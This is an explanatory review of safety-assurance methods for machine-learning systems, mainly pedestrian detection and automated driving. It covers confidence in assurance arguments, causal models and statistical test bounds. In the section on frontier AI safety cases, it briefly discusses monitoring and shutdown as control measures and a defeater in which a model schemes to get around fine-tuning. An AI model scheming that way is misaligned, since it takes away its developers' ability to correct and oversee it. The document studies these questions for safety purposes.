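Cheng and colleagues define a detection as safe if the predicted box fully contains the annotator's box. Since no detector of the time did this reliably, they add software that enlarges every prediction. The developer measures how much each predicted box in the training images must grow to cover the annotator's box. In the paper's example, three boxes need to be 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 times as wide, and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 times as high. The developer takes the largest figure for each dimension, so in operation the software makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. This more than doubles the area that the car must avoid. It also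 doesn't protect a person whom the network misses altogether, since there is no box to enlarge.

The safety argument uses these statements:

| | Statement |
|---|---|
| E1 | Any property that holds for all training images holds for all images in the operating domain |
| E2 | In every training image, the enlarged box covers the annotator's label |
| E3 | In every training image, the label covers the actual pedestrian |
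| E4 | If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C |
| G1 | In every image in the operating domain, the enlarged box covers the actual pedestrian |

When Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into logic and checked it with a theorem prover called PVS, they could not derive G1 from E1 and E2 alone, because E2 is about labels and G1 is about people. Informally, the two seem sufficient, since the enlarged boxes work on the training images and those images resemble the road. G1 does follow once E3 and E4 are added. E2, E3 and E4 together establish that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian in every training image, and E1 extends this to the road.

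E4 is trivial, and a human reader fills it in without noticing. E3 is a factual claim about the annotators' work, and it is false if even one label cuts off a trailing foot.

The missing statement also causes a problem when engineers combine confidence scores. Some assign a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and merge the figures with a formula such as Dempster's rule. With 100% confidence in E1 and E2, they might conclude that they have 100% confidence in G1, although G1 doesn't follow from E1 and E2. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat a combined score as only an upper bound until someone proves that the evidence implies the claim.

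Their own proof depends on E1, which they call extremely strong and say they adopted to keep the example simple. Under E1, a network that makes no mistakes on its training images will never make one on the road. Taken literally, E1 also implies that every pairing of predicted and true boxes on the road already occurs in the training set, because "occurs in the training set" is a property that all the training images share. No real dataset meets that condition. They mention a weaker alternative from learning theory, which limits how much worse a network probably does on new images. G1 would then hold only with some probability, and the argument would again depend on how the developer sampled the images.

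A follow-up, *Unaligned but Safe* (2022), derives how much a predicted box must be enlarged to guarantee that it fully covers the object, even in the worst case, whenever its overlap score reaches a chosen threshold. The enlargement can be large. For example, a predicted box that covers exactly the left half of a pedestrian scores 0.5, and software that stretches it equally on both sides must triple its width to reach the pedestrian's right edge. But the developer no longer has to rely on the score correlating with safety, because the guarantee follows from geometry.

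Neither proof requires knowing what causes the detector's errors, but that knowledge matters when deciding whether to believe E1. A developer who finds that the network relies on the shape of people's legs has good reason to doubt that it will detect wheelchair users as well.

### Weighing evidence against the opposite claim

Bloomfield and Rushby, who both specialise in the assurance of critical software, proposed a method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that uses logic for the steps between claims and probability for the evidence that supports them. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they argue that when subclaims only "strongly suggest" a conclusion, either the reasoning is fallacious or a subclaim is missing. E3 was one such missing subclaim. By the same standard, the leap in Burton's formula is a sign that the argument is unfinished.

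Logic can't establish the evidence itself. A reviewer might ask how probable the claim is given the evidence, but the answer can be high simply because everybody already believed the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how well the evidence discriminates between the claim and its denial. Philosophers call such quantities confirmation measures, and one of them goes back to the codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the Second World War:

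Weight of evidence = log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)]

C is the claim and E is the evidence. The weight is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative if the evidence counts against the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a software example with probabilities they say they "plucked from the air". Correct software passes its tests with a probability of 98.53%, but incorrect software also passes with a probability of 33.07%, partly because the method of judging test results is unreliable. The ratio of these probabilities is about 3, which gives a pass a weight of 0.47 (the base-10 logarithm of the ratio). Software that passes is still 99.49% likely to be correct, because the probability was already about 98.5% before the tests. If it had started at 50%, a pass would have raised it only to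 75%.

In a second version, the developer first requires good evidence that the specification is testable. Correct software then has a 99.45% probability of passing and incorrect software 13.33%, which raises the ratio to 7.5 and the weight to 0.87. Almost all of the improvement comes from incorrect software being less likely to pass.

More evidence of the same kind may add little. Once the warehouse robot has stopped in 3,000 crossings, we expect it to stop in the next hundred. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second item of evidence helps most when it would be surprising given the first item alone, but expected if the claim is also true. A developer with good test results may therefore learn more from analysing the code than from testing again.

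They also distinguish a measurement from the useful claim someone wants to draw from it. Their example is a wartime survey of American aircraft returning from combat, which found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The survey covered only aircraft that had survived, and the statistician Abraham Wald concluded that those with heavy engine damage had not. He therefore recommended armour for the engines, even though the figures seemed to favour the fuselage.

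Wald needs a causal assumption to rule out one explanation of the figures in favour of another. If enemy fire had rarely reached the engines, the same survey would have been consistent with very robust engines. Assurance 2.0 formally requires only evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were false, not a causal demonstration. In practice, an engineer often needs some causal knowledge to work out what would be likely in that case.

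### Defeaters and residual doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting defeaters, which contradict a claim outright, from undercutting defeaters, which weaken the link between the claim and its evidence. A film of the warehouse robot hitting somebody rebuts the claim that it always stops. The discovery that everyone in the test wore a high-visibility jacket undercuts the claim, because the robot may still be safe but the test is weaker evidence that it is.

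In one example, a developer reports that a system "passed N tests" as evidence of its reliability. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. The report is useful evidence only if the developer can state that the system passed N tests in succession, with no other failures.

Until somebody resolves a defeater, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. These claims don't count as false, since a flaw in the evidence doesn't make the system dangerous. The developer can refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or accept a residual doubt whose risk is small enough. But small doubts can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved questions from an automatic code checker might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

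The search ends when the developer and reviewers are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision, though nobody can prove this. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an earlier proposal to express confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, such as eight out of ten. That method does not define how much each resolved defeater should increase confidence, and a developer could improve the score by listing doubts that are easy to dismiss.

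For conventional systems, such as flight controls, Bloomfield and Rushby ask assessors to exclude rival explanations and also to have "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Such understanding also lets the same amount of testing support a longer forecast. Without any other information, n hours of failure-free testing make another n failure-free hours only about 50% likely. If assessors are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, the same test can support a forecast of about 10n failure-free hours. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so its developer can't justify the longer forecast in this way.

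### An application to frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, applies Assurance 2.0 to the hacking template that Feakins and colleagues criticised. Barrett's team thought an argument from inability might be enough for the models of the time, but expected more capable models to need arguments based on control or trustworthiness.

To illustrate the method, they work out part of the argument for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. In one branch, monitoring would detect any novel attack within one day, the developer would revise the safety case within the next five, and the model would go offline within one more. In another, past attacks serve as evidence that an AI-enabled attack would not cause more than $1 billion of harm in those seven days.

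Writing out the steps makes the weak points easier to find. The seven-day total holds only if nobody delays between steps. Attackers try to avoid detection, and some exploit a weakness for long periods before anyone notices. A successful shutdown drill doesn't show that executives would follow the procedure when it costs them money. The appeal to past attacks is especially weak because AI may change how quickly an attack does damage.

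High confidence in a conclusion is also hard to reach because the probabilities of its components are multiplied. For a fragment with only seven components, Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby report the team's illustrative confidence in the three steps as 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for removal, which multiply to 22%.

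To make such estimates more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues built a panel from 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave each instance an expert role, such as economist or policy analyst, and let the panel revise its forecasts over up to five rounds. On 100 questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities matched the frequency of events better than human forecasts on the website Metaculus. The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be justified. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and the estimate for the possibility that a model schemes to get around fine-tuning was 19%.

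Repeated runs gave similar answers, but this is evidence of consistency, not accuracy, because fifty copies of one model can share the same mistake. The team could also check the panel's answers to the forecasting questions against outcomes, but nobody has a comparable record for doubts about safety cases.

Barrett and colleagues also found a circularity. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee a novel attack. If some doubt about the monitoring remains, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the resulting risk, which is hard without foreseeing the attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that less depends on prediction.

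### Whether the numbers can be trusted

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. By altering the inventors' examples, they got implausible results from all 12 methods. In one case that Bloomfield and Rushby recount, reducing confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

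Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the other methods use one calculation to decide both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers judge soundness first. If they had only 0.01% confidence in a hazard list, they would reject it before doing any calculations. They use the numbers afterwards to compare arguments and find weak spots, and the absolute values matter much less.

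They have also changed how they calculate confidence. Their earlier methods either multiplied confidence in the subclaims or added up the doubts, so confidence shrank as the argument grew. They no longer recommend these methods for general use. In the new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an independent analysis gives 90%, the two doubts are multiplied (5% × 10% = 0.5%), so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying the confidences is still correct for a chain of steps that must all succeed, such as detection, revision and removal, so the 22% figure does not change.

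This reply deals well with extreme counterexamples but is less helpful for a claim in which reviewers have 80% confidence, because the method sets no general threshold for accepting evidence. The new rules can also lower confidence when favourable evidence is added, which should not happen. In the unreachable-code example, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by 90% confidence that the two analyses are sufficiently diverse and independent. The result is 89.5%, lower than the 95% from testing alone. The assumption of independence also failed when Knight and Leveson compared programs by different students.

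The hardest probability to justify is often P(E | not C), the probability of seeing the evidence if the safety claim is false. For a hacking test, this is the probability that a dangerous model would fail the exercises. Reviewers can guess it, but a developer could also estimate it by giving the same exercises and tools to a model that has already demonstrated the relevant skills and counting how often it fails. That estimate would be easier to defend than a guess, at least for dangerous models similar to the one tested.

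## Causal models and the errors that correlation can produce

Developers choosing between safety measures, such as matt flooring or more pictures of hooded coats, need more than a failure rate. Gansch and colleagues, who work at Bosch and two German research institutes, make the strongest case that such decisions need a causal model. They argue that safety engineers have to know how faults spread through a system, which correlations can't show, and that causal knowledge still applies in conditions outside those tested. In their first example, an engineer acts on a correlation and makes a car camera perform worse.

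### Networks with causal arrows

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a probability table that depends only on the variables whose arrows lead into it, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination. For the camera, let W be the weather, L the luminance of an object (how much light comes from it) and M the event that the camera misses the object:

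P(W, L, M) = P(W) · P(L | W) · P(M | L, W)

The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network need not follow causes. An analyst could draw them from M to luminance and weather, recompute the probability tables with Bayes' theorem, and describe the same data equally well.

In a causal Bayesian network every arrow runs from a cause to its effect, so an analyst can also work out what an intervention would do. Setting luminance to high means deleting the arrows that lead into luminance and leaving everything else alone. The middle table drops out:

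P(W, M | do(L = high)) = P(W) · P(M | L = high, W)

The direction of an arrow in a causal model matters even with two variables. An object's dimness and a camera's failure to detect it are each evidence of the other. But shining a lamp on the object changes how likely the camera is to miss it, whereas editing the camera's output doesn't change the light.

### Why brighter images can be worse

Gansch and colleagues give the following illustrative figures, which do not come from a deployed system. The last two columns list values for low, medium and high luminance, in that order.

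| Weather | Share of objects | How often each luminance occurs | Objects missed at each luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 5%, 40%, 55% | 4.0%, 3.5%, 4.0% |
| Rain | 30% | 20%, 60%, 20% | 7.5%, 7.0%, 8.0% |
| Snow | 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 11.0%, 9.0%, 10.5% |

Overall, the camera misses 5.5% of objects. It does best at medium luminance in every kind of weather. High luminance is no better than low luminance in sun, and is worse than low luminance in rain.

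In a sample of 100,000 objects, 40,000 have high luminance. Of these, 33,000 appear in sun, 6,000 in rain and 1,000 in snow. The camera misses 1,320, 480 and 105 of them respectively, for a total of 1,905, or 4.76%. That is well below 5.5%, but only because 82.5% of the bright objects appear in sunshine, when the camera misses few objects anyway.

To find the effect of luminance itself, an analyst keeps the weather as it is for all objects, the same adjustment that corrected the speed limiter figures:

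P(M | do(L = high)) = 0.6 × 4.0% + 0.3 × 8.0% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

Repeating both calculations for the other levels reverses the advice:

| Luminance | Missed when engineers observe this level | Missed if engineers set this level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

(The Gansch and colleagues conference slides print 4.76% for setting luminance to low, apparently by mistake, since the tables give 5.75%.)

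An engineer who reads the middle column will add software that brightens the images before the detector processes them. In the example, this software makes about half of the medium images bright and raises the share of missed objects from 5.5% with the unmodified camera to 5.66%. An engineer who reads the right-hand column will aim for medium brightness instead. Software that darkens two-fifths of the bright images and leaves the medium ones alone lowers the share to 5.39%. Both designs still miss well over the 5.10% that would be missed if every image had medium luminance, partly because they leave nine-tenths of the dark images dark.

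These differences are small, and since Gansch and colleagues chose the probabilities, the example shows that the mistake is possible but not that it is common. The model also uses the same table for the light in the scene and for the brightness that software gives the image afterwards, an assumption that a real project would have to test. If strong light has already turned part of an image pure white, darkening the file will not recover a pedestrian in that part. The predicted improvement can therefore be wrong even when all the arrows are correct, because the engineer has changed something slightly different from the variable in the model.

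### Fault trees and the occlusion example

Fault trees are causal models too. They connect a failure to basic events through AND and OR gates. Each event either happens or does not, and the standard calculation treats the basic events as independent. Under that assumption there are no confounders, so P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)) for any basic event X, and engineers can interpret the tree's conditional probabilities as causal effects.

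Assuming that causes of failure are unrelated is reasonable for a relay and a pump with separate power supplies, but less so for traffic. Gansch and colleagues model a car with two kinds of sensor, each with its own software, and a fusion step that rarely misses an object unless both sensors miss it. The first sensor performs poorly when objects are small or occluded (blocked from view), and the second when objects are distant or traffic is dense. A fault tree treats these four conditions as unrelated. The causal network adds arrows from traffic density and object size to occlusion, because other cars block the view and small objects are easier to hide. It also allows three degrees of occlusion instead of the tree's two.

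Engineers often rank the conditions by Birnbaum importance, which measures how fast the probability of the overall failure rises with the probability of one basic event. The table gives it as extra missed objects per 10,000. The last column gives the equivalent difference under intervention, derived from other ratios in the paper.

| Condition | Fault tree | Causal network, by association | Causal network, by intervention |
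|---|---|---|---|
| Distant object | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Small object | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Largely hidden object | 3.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Dense traffic | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Occlusion ranks third in the fault tree. In the network, it ranks first by association but last by intervention. Dense traffic explains the rise from third to first. According to the paper's tables, 62% of largely hidden objects appear in dense traffic, compared with 40% of all objects, so when something blocks the first sensor's view, the second sensor often performs poorly too. The association between occlusion and harm therefore includes harm that traffic causes through the second sensor. For this reason, Gansch and colleagues warn against applying fault tree metrics to a network and interpreting them causally.

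They recommend two measures that use the do-operator. The average causal effect is a difference, and the relative causal effect is a ratio:

ACE = P(Y | do(X = x)) − P(Y | do(X = x_ref))

RCE = P(Y | do(X = x)) ÷ P(Y | do(X = x_ref))

Here x_ref is a reference state, such as no occlusion. If every object were largely hidden, the system would miss about 3.7 per 10,000, and if none were hidden, it would miss about 0.9. The ACE is therefore about 2.8 per 10,000, and the RCE is 3.95. A plain comparison of hidden and unhidden objects in the same model gives a ratio of nearly eight.

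The choice of reference also affects the ranking. Largely hidden objects rank above small ones, whose RCE against normal-sized objects is 2.66, when the reference is no occlusion, but they fall to 2.41 and last place when the reference is everything that is not largely hidden. Dense traffic ranks first in both cases, with an RCE of 9.64 against light traffic. Gansch and colleagues trace 82% of its effect through the second sensor and 2% through occlusion, and the rest appears only when traffic impairs both sensors at once. A developer would do better to improve the second sensor in dense traffic than to train the first to detect largely hidden objects.

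The comparison is a little unfair to fault trees. Engineers who know about a shared cause can include it in a tree by repeating it in several branches. Gansch and colleagues also changed two things between the models, linking the network's conditions and making its gates slightly imperfect. They attribute small differences between the two sets of results to both changes.

### Calculating effects from records, and getting the graph wrong

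Trials could answer some of these questions directly, but some trials aren't permitted, such as icing a public road to see which cars skid. In *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) explain when engineers can instead calculate an effect from ordinary records. Four of these researchers also worked on the camera example.

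If the graph is right, an analyst needs a set of measured variables that meets the back-door criterion. None of the variables may be an effect of X, and together they must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Weather meets the criterion for the camera, because the only such path runs from luminance back to weather and on to the missed object. The analyst then averages over the set, as in the calculation that gave 5.85%. The analyst also needs enough records for every combination of values, including bright objects in snow, which make up only 1% of the total here.

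Adjusting for more variables as a precaution can create an error. Suppose test cars upload a recording whenever visibility is poor or the driver brakes hard. Every uploaded recording with good visibility then contains hard braking, because the car would not have sent it otherwise. An analyst who studies only the uploads may conclude that clear weather makes people brake. Statisticians call a common effect like the upload a collider, and adjusting for one creates a correlation between unrelated causes.

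A wrong arrow can distort an estimate as much as a missing variable can. If an engineer drew the arrow from luminance to weather, weather would become one of the ways luminance acts, there would be nothing to adjust for, and the estimate would again be 4.76%. Both diagrams fit the records perfectly, so more camera data would not help the engineer choose between them. The engineer rejects the reversed arrow because lighting up an object does not clear the sky.

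If nobody recorded the weather, the effect can't be calculated without further assumptions. The camera missed 1,905 of the 40,000 bright objects, but the records don't show how many of the other 60,000 it would have missed had they been bright. It might have missed none of them or all of them. P(M | do(L = high)) could therefore be anywhere from 1.9% to 61.9%, a range too wide to help anyone choose a brightness setting.

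Agreement with past data is weak evidence that a causal graph is right. Koopmann and colleagues built one small model to represent reality and another to represent an expert's attempt to model it, in which heavy rain had different causes. The expert's model still matched the frequency of heavy rain exactly. A measure that also accounted for dependencies between variables detected a difference, but they note that even this measure can show only that two models fit the same observations. They offer their scores as guidance for experts, not as grounds for a decision.

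Software that derives graphs from data has the same limit. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports 200 such graphs, one for each driving scenario, and several checks on them. Some checks compare the independences that a graph implies with those in the data, and both camera diagrams would pass these. Another adds a randomly generated common cause and tests whether the estimated effect changes. An estimate that passes is numerically stable, but a random variable is a poor substitute for a real common cause that nobody recorded, such as the weather.

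### Structural causal world models

A causal Bayesian network covers the variables chosen for one analysis. An assurance argument needs many analyses, and the people who write the requirements, run the simulator and monitor the finished vehicle may each make different assumptions about, for example, fog. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues (2026) propose a single formal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model covers the environment, the context and the system's own state, in a form that both people and software can check.

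The proposal builds on structural causal models, in which an equation determines each variable from its causes and from influences outside the model. With such equations an analyst can ask what would have happened in a particular case, which probability tables alone do not generally allow. To the causal links Zou and colleagues add symbolic constraints and probabilities. A simplified braking example (not theirs) gives an idea of how the parts could fit together:

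- Equation: braking distance = v² ÷ (2μg), where v is speed, μ is road friction and g is 9.81 m/s²
- Constraint: the braking distance must be shorter than the distance at which the car detects an obstacle
- Probabilities: how often μ falls to 0.4, and how far the sensors can see in fog

At 20 metres per second, a car needs about 25 metres to brake when the friction coefficient μ is 0.8 and 51 metres when it is 0.4. If fog cuts detection to 45 metres, the car can stop in time on the dry road but not on the slippery one, where it would have to slow to below 19 metres per second (and further to allow for reaction time). Zou and colleagues want to use the model as this example does, to identify hazards, set requirements and choose what to monitor. They also intend it for fields other than driving, but their examples are all about driving. Those examples illustrate hazard analysis and deriving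 requirements, so they don't yet show that the method makes a vehicle safer.

The name is easily confused with the "world models" that AI developers train to predict what a scene will look like next. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026), Zou points out that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with collisions, while an assurance argument often has to establish how safety changes when visibility deteriorates. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review citing 163 works, Yu (2026) finds that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors in anything from memory to planning can lead to unsafe decisions. According to Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026), no existing benchmark is adequate for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

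A hand-built causal model avoids some of these problems at considerable expense. Koopmann and colleagues worked out what an analyst would have to measure to estimate how much a slippery road increases danger. They limited the model to one car, with no other vehicle affecting its behaviour, and still arrived at nine variables:

- tyre temperature, pressure, type and wet grip
- wheel slip and slip angle
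- forward speed
- planned steering and planned acceleration

A drone filming the road can't record most of these nine variables. Even if an analyst divided each into only three levels, estimating this one effect would require data from both slippery and normal roads for all 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. A statistical model could fill in the gaps, but it would add its own assumptions.

*Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems (2024)* describes identifying a causal model's equations from data as substantially more difficult than finding its graph, and recommends taking the equations from established knowledge of motion, control and planning. That works for braking distance, but nobody has an equation for how a neural network responds to a half-hidden cyclist. That response is the least understood part of the system, and it has to go into the model as measured frequencies.

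Reusing an existing safety analysis saves some of the work of building a causal model. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes turning the links of a fault tree into the arrows of a Bayesian network. But if the tree treats traffic and occlusion as unrelated, the network will too, unless somebody adds an arrow between them. The open challenges that Gansch and colleagues list include verifying the finished network, expert modelling, and the large amount of data that rare events require.

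### Does the example also rule out correlation for failure rates?

The camera example supports what Gansch and colleagues say about choosing safety measures. It gives less support to their claim about the safety argument as a whole, because the starting figure of 5.5% is an observed probability. That figure stays the same whichever way the causal arrows point, even if nobody records the weather.

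The 4.76% figure is the correct probability that the unmodified camera will miss an object, given that the object is bright, and a car could use it to decide when to drive more cautiously. It is misleading when someone treats it as a forecast of the effect of making the images brighter.

The two-sensor example supports the same conclusion. Ignoring the shared influence of traffic and combining the sensors' separate miss rates as if they were independent gives an expected 1.76 missed objects per 10,000, when the true figure in the model is 1.86. That estimate is about 5% too low, but the same influence had a larger effect on the list of things to fix, where it moved occlusion from last place to first. If the dependence were stronger, the estimated failure rate could be badly wrong too. A developer can avoid an error in the failure rate by testing the complete system, provided there is time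 to collect enough objects to see such rare failures.

An overall detection rate can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector on real driving images. It detected 65% of the people in them, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Their method estimates a rate for each combination of weather and time of day, then weights the rates by how often each combination occurs. It needs no causal graph, and they avoid a network covering the whole system because such networks are hard to build and maintain. The weighted average agrees with the pooled 65%, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as large because it accounts for how little is known about the detector's performance in fog. Buyers who want to know whether the detector works in fog need more foggy images, which they can collect without knowing why fog is a problem.

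Engineers can sometimes use the same weighting to estimate the failure rate in a new place. If the camera moved to a region with 30% sun, 30% rain and 40% snow, its share of missed objects would rise from 5.5% to about 7.5%, provided that the rate within each kind of weather stayed the same. Whether those rates stay the same depends on what causes the misses. In a colder region, the snow might be drier, or ice might form on the lens, and the old rate for snow would no longer apply. Engineers who know that the camera misses objects in snow because flakes block its view, and not because white cars blend into white roads, can at least judge whether the new region's snow will cause the same problem.

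## Statistical tests on representative samples

A buyer may only want to know how often a camera misses objects, though an engineer would need to know why in order to improve it. A developer can test the system on cases representative of those it will meet in use, without examining how it works, and calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. This is the strongest argument for doing without a causal demonstration, because the calculation is the same whatever makes the system fail.

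### The bound for a test without failures

Suppose a system fails in each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. It gets through n cases without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less, the developer can rule out p, and every higher failure rate, with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the number of cases needed:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

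The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995, so the warehouse robot's 3,000 crossings were just enough. Conversely, n successes in a row support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

The probability that a robot is safe after passing a test at 95% confidence depends on both the result and what the team had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

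*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) includes such prior beliefs and calculates the least confidence an assessor can justify after n classifications. Under the less restrictive of two sets of beliefs, a single false alarm or missed object reduces that confidence to zero, because those beliefs allow that the only safe systems may be ones that never make that kind of error, and one error would rule them out. An assessor who has seen a failure needs more specific prior knowledge to get any confidence from this calculation.

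### What the bound assumes

The bound depends on four assumptions, and the table shows how much the claim about the robot weakens when one of them fails. The examples are invented.

| Assumption | How it might fail | What 3,000 crossings without a failure then support |
|---|---|---|
| The system is fixed | An update arrives halfway through | Below 1 in 500 for the new version |
| Cases are independent | 30 people cross 100 times each, and the robot treats each person the same way every time | Below about 1 in 10 |
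| Frequencies match those in use | Some situations are up to five times as common in use as in the test | Below 1 in 200 |
| Labels are correct | The log misses half of all failures | Below 1 in 500 |

The third row follows from a short calculation. Let f(i) be the chance of failure in situation i. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the test, then

Σ P_use(i) · f(i) ≤ k · Σ P_test(i) · f(i)

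so the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. If a situation occurs in use but could never have come up in the test, no value of k is large enough, and the test gives no bound at all.

None of the four assumptions is about what causes failures, and the best way to make the frequencies match doesn't require causal knowledge either. The team can draw test cases at random from recordings of ordinary working days. Tall boxes, wet floors and hooded coats will then appear about as often as they do in use, and so will conditions nobody thought to list. This is an advantage over a causal model, which covers only the variables somebody put into it.

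But the recordings cover only past conditions, and Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that an operating domain can shift over time and produce conditions the designers never considered. Independence can also be hard to judge without causal knowledge. Whether 100 crossings by one person count as 100 cases or as one depends on what the robot reacts to. If it reacts to clothing, and everyone wears the same overalls every day, the log contains much less information than its length suggests.

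### Millions of kilometres for each version

The same calculation works for distance. Suppose a developer wants to show that an automated car drives at least 3.85 million km between collisions on average. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 11.6 million km without a collision, which is three times the target distance. One collision raises the requirement to about 18 million km, and two raise it to about 24 million.

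A car that just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing the 11.6 million km without a collision. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even a car ten times as safe has a collision about one time in four. The developer therefore needs a car much safer than the target or a much longer test.

The distance required is inversely proportional to the target failure rate, because rarer failures take longer to show up. Lab Manager quotes George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania as saying that people may be happy with 95% or 97% performance in machine learning, but that he would like error rates of 10⁻⁹ in safety-critical systems. A developer would need about three billion error-free cases to support an error rate of 10⁻⁹, but only 100 to support one below 3%.

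Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) call this problem the "Approval Trap" in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of the paper's examples, with invented figures, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. To show through test driving alone that a system does no worse, BMW would need 20 million hours without such an injury, which would take 1,000 cars driving day and night over two years.

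A fleet of 100 test cars that each cover 10,000 km a month takes nearly a year to drive 11.6 million km, and by then the developer will probably have changed the software. The result applies to the version that was tested. To reuse the distance for a new version, the developer has to argue that the update did not make collisions more likely, which is a causal claim that is difficult to support for a neural network. Some developers shorten the test by extrapolating from near-misses, which requires a reliable relationship between near-misses and collisions.

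### Adjusting a test result for doubts about the data

The fourth assumption, that the labels are correct, is easier to check than the others because people can recheck a sample of them. Suppose a network passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, which gives a recall (the share of objects found) of 99.5%, above the target of 98%. Reviewers then recheck 1,000 labels and find three wrong.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain beliefs, to combine opinions about a network with opinions about the evidence for it. The method divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give the formulas for r observations in favour of the claim and s against it:

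b = r ÷ (r + s + 2), d = s ÷ (r + s + 2), u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The 2 acts like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a small sample leaves more uncertainty than a large one. If t is the belief that the labels are right, the opinion about recall becomes:

b′ = t · b, d′ = t · d, u′ = 1 − t · (b + d)

Herd and Burton call this trust discounting. It moves some belief and disbelief into uncertainty, because a test with doubtful labels is weaker evidence for or against the network. The new estimate of recall is b′ + u′/2, which counts half of the uncertainty as success.

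Here t is 997/1,002, or 99.5%. The formulas also define a probability distribution for the recall, and the last column gives the lower end of a 95% interval from that distribution.

| | Uncertainty | Estimated recall | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.005% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Discounted for label errors | 0.5% | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Discounted by a further 1% | 1.5% | 98.76% | 96.3% |

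The label errors alone leave the lower limit just above the 98% target. The limit falls below the target if reviewers withhold another 1% of their trust in the test, for instance because they suspect that the images omit part of the operating domain. Whether the network passes then depends on this doubt, which is much harder to measure than the three label errors.

Even after ten million tests, the uncertainty in the second row would stay at about 0.5%, because nearly all of it comes from the label check. The developer should therefore check more labels rather than run more tests, which isn't apparent from the recall figure alone.

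However, the discount is not a statistical bound. Finding three wrong labels in 1,000 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.9%. In a rough worst case, with that error rate and every wrong label hiding a missed object, the recall would still be about 98.5%. Herd and Burton acknowledge that somebody still has to test how well their distributions capture the real uncertainty.

In their own experiment, they trained a network on German traffic signs, and it found 470 of the 480 roadworks signs in the test set, a recall of 98%. They lowered this to 95.6% to allow for the small sample, and then to 94% because the network's confidence scores didn't perfectly match its accuracy. The first reduction makes sense. The second is doubtful, because the recall already counts the ten misses, whatever their confidence scores, so the mismatch is a reason to distrust the scores rather than the recall.

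A third discount allows for combinations of weather, light and road conditions that are missing from the test data. If the data cover 99% of the combinations, the lower limit falls to 91%, and at 90% coverage it falls to 70%. Penalising gaps is sensible, but the formula gives every combination equal weight, however often it occurs.

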